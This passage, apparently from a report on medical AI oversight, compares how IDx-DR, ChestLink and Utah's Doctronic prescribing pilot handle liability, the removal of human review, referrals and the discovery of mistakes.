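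Liability was unclear from the start. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance for the AI. But the state found that Doctronic's terms of service ruled out liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and later reported changes to clarify liability. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a commentary by the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello, who found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received.

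The federal legal basis is also weak. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A company that relies on that signal has no federal authorisation to cite if the FDA later decides to intervene.

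These questions now affect more patients. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah's programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on.

### How the three justifications compare

| | IDx-DR | ChestLink | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unreviewed | Every result from usable images | Reports on high-confidence normal X-rays | Most renewals, but only from phase 3 |
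| Cost of a mistake | Up to a year's delay in treating eye disease | Disease that no radiologist looks for | Harm from a medicine that no longer suits the patient |
| What replaces the reviewer | Evidence from a trial, image checks, specialist examination after a referral | High threshold, supervised running beforehand, daily summaries | Limited drug list, set questions, referral, sampling |
| Who accepted the remaining risk | The FDA, then each clinic | The maker and the EU certification body, then each hospital | Two state offices and the company |
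| What brings a clinician back | An unusable image or a positive result | Lower confidence in an image | A referral, or a state decision to change or end the pilot |

All three systems have a limited task, but they differ in how many ways they can be wrong. IDx-DR looks for one disease in a defined group of patients, so a trial could test nearly everything it does. ChestLink gives only one answer, but "normal" means that it has ruled out every abnormality a radiologist would report. Doctronic is legally limited to continuing a treatment, but its task is medically broad because each drug on the list can become unsafe for different reasons. A company that describes its own system as narrow should therefore count the ways it can be wrong, not the answers it can give.

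The rules for referring cases differ just as much. ChestLink refers an image when its confidence in the answer is low, as it did for most images in the Finnish example. IDx-DR refers a patient without a result only when the photographs are poor, so a good photograph of a borderline case still gets a definite answer. Doctronic relies partly on what patients report, so it may not refer someone who doesn't know that her kidneys are failing or who lies to get the medicine. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state concluded that the safeguards protect typical users reasonably well.

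Of the three systems, only Doctronic has an agreement that removes human review in formal stages. ChestLink had a long supervised period before certification, and IDx-DR had a trial. A trial is enough if its patients and conditions resemble those in later use and the software stays the same. Staged removal can reveal problems that a trial would miss, such as an unusual combination of medicines, but it protects patients only if a bad result prevents the next stage from starting. Utah's agreement with Legion sets a numerical threshold for this, but its agreement with Doctronic does not.

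Mistakes are also likely to be discovered in different ways. A patient whose disease IDx-DR misses should be tested again within a year. With ChestLink, the doctor who ordered the X-ray may question a normal report if the patient remains ill. With Doctronic, the doctor who first prescribed the medicine may not know about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it adds the renewal to the Surescripts records.

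The sorting software from the earlier sections is most like ChestLink, because most of its unreviewed outputs are labels that mean "nothing urgent here" and uncertain cases go to a specialist. But unlike a patient with a missed tumour, who may return with symptoms, a person whose side-effect report was missed has no reason to write again. The company therefore has to look for missed reports itself, which is the purpose of the yearly sample in the specimen.
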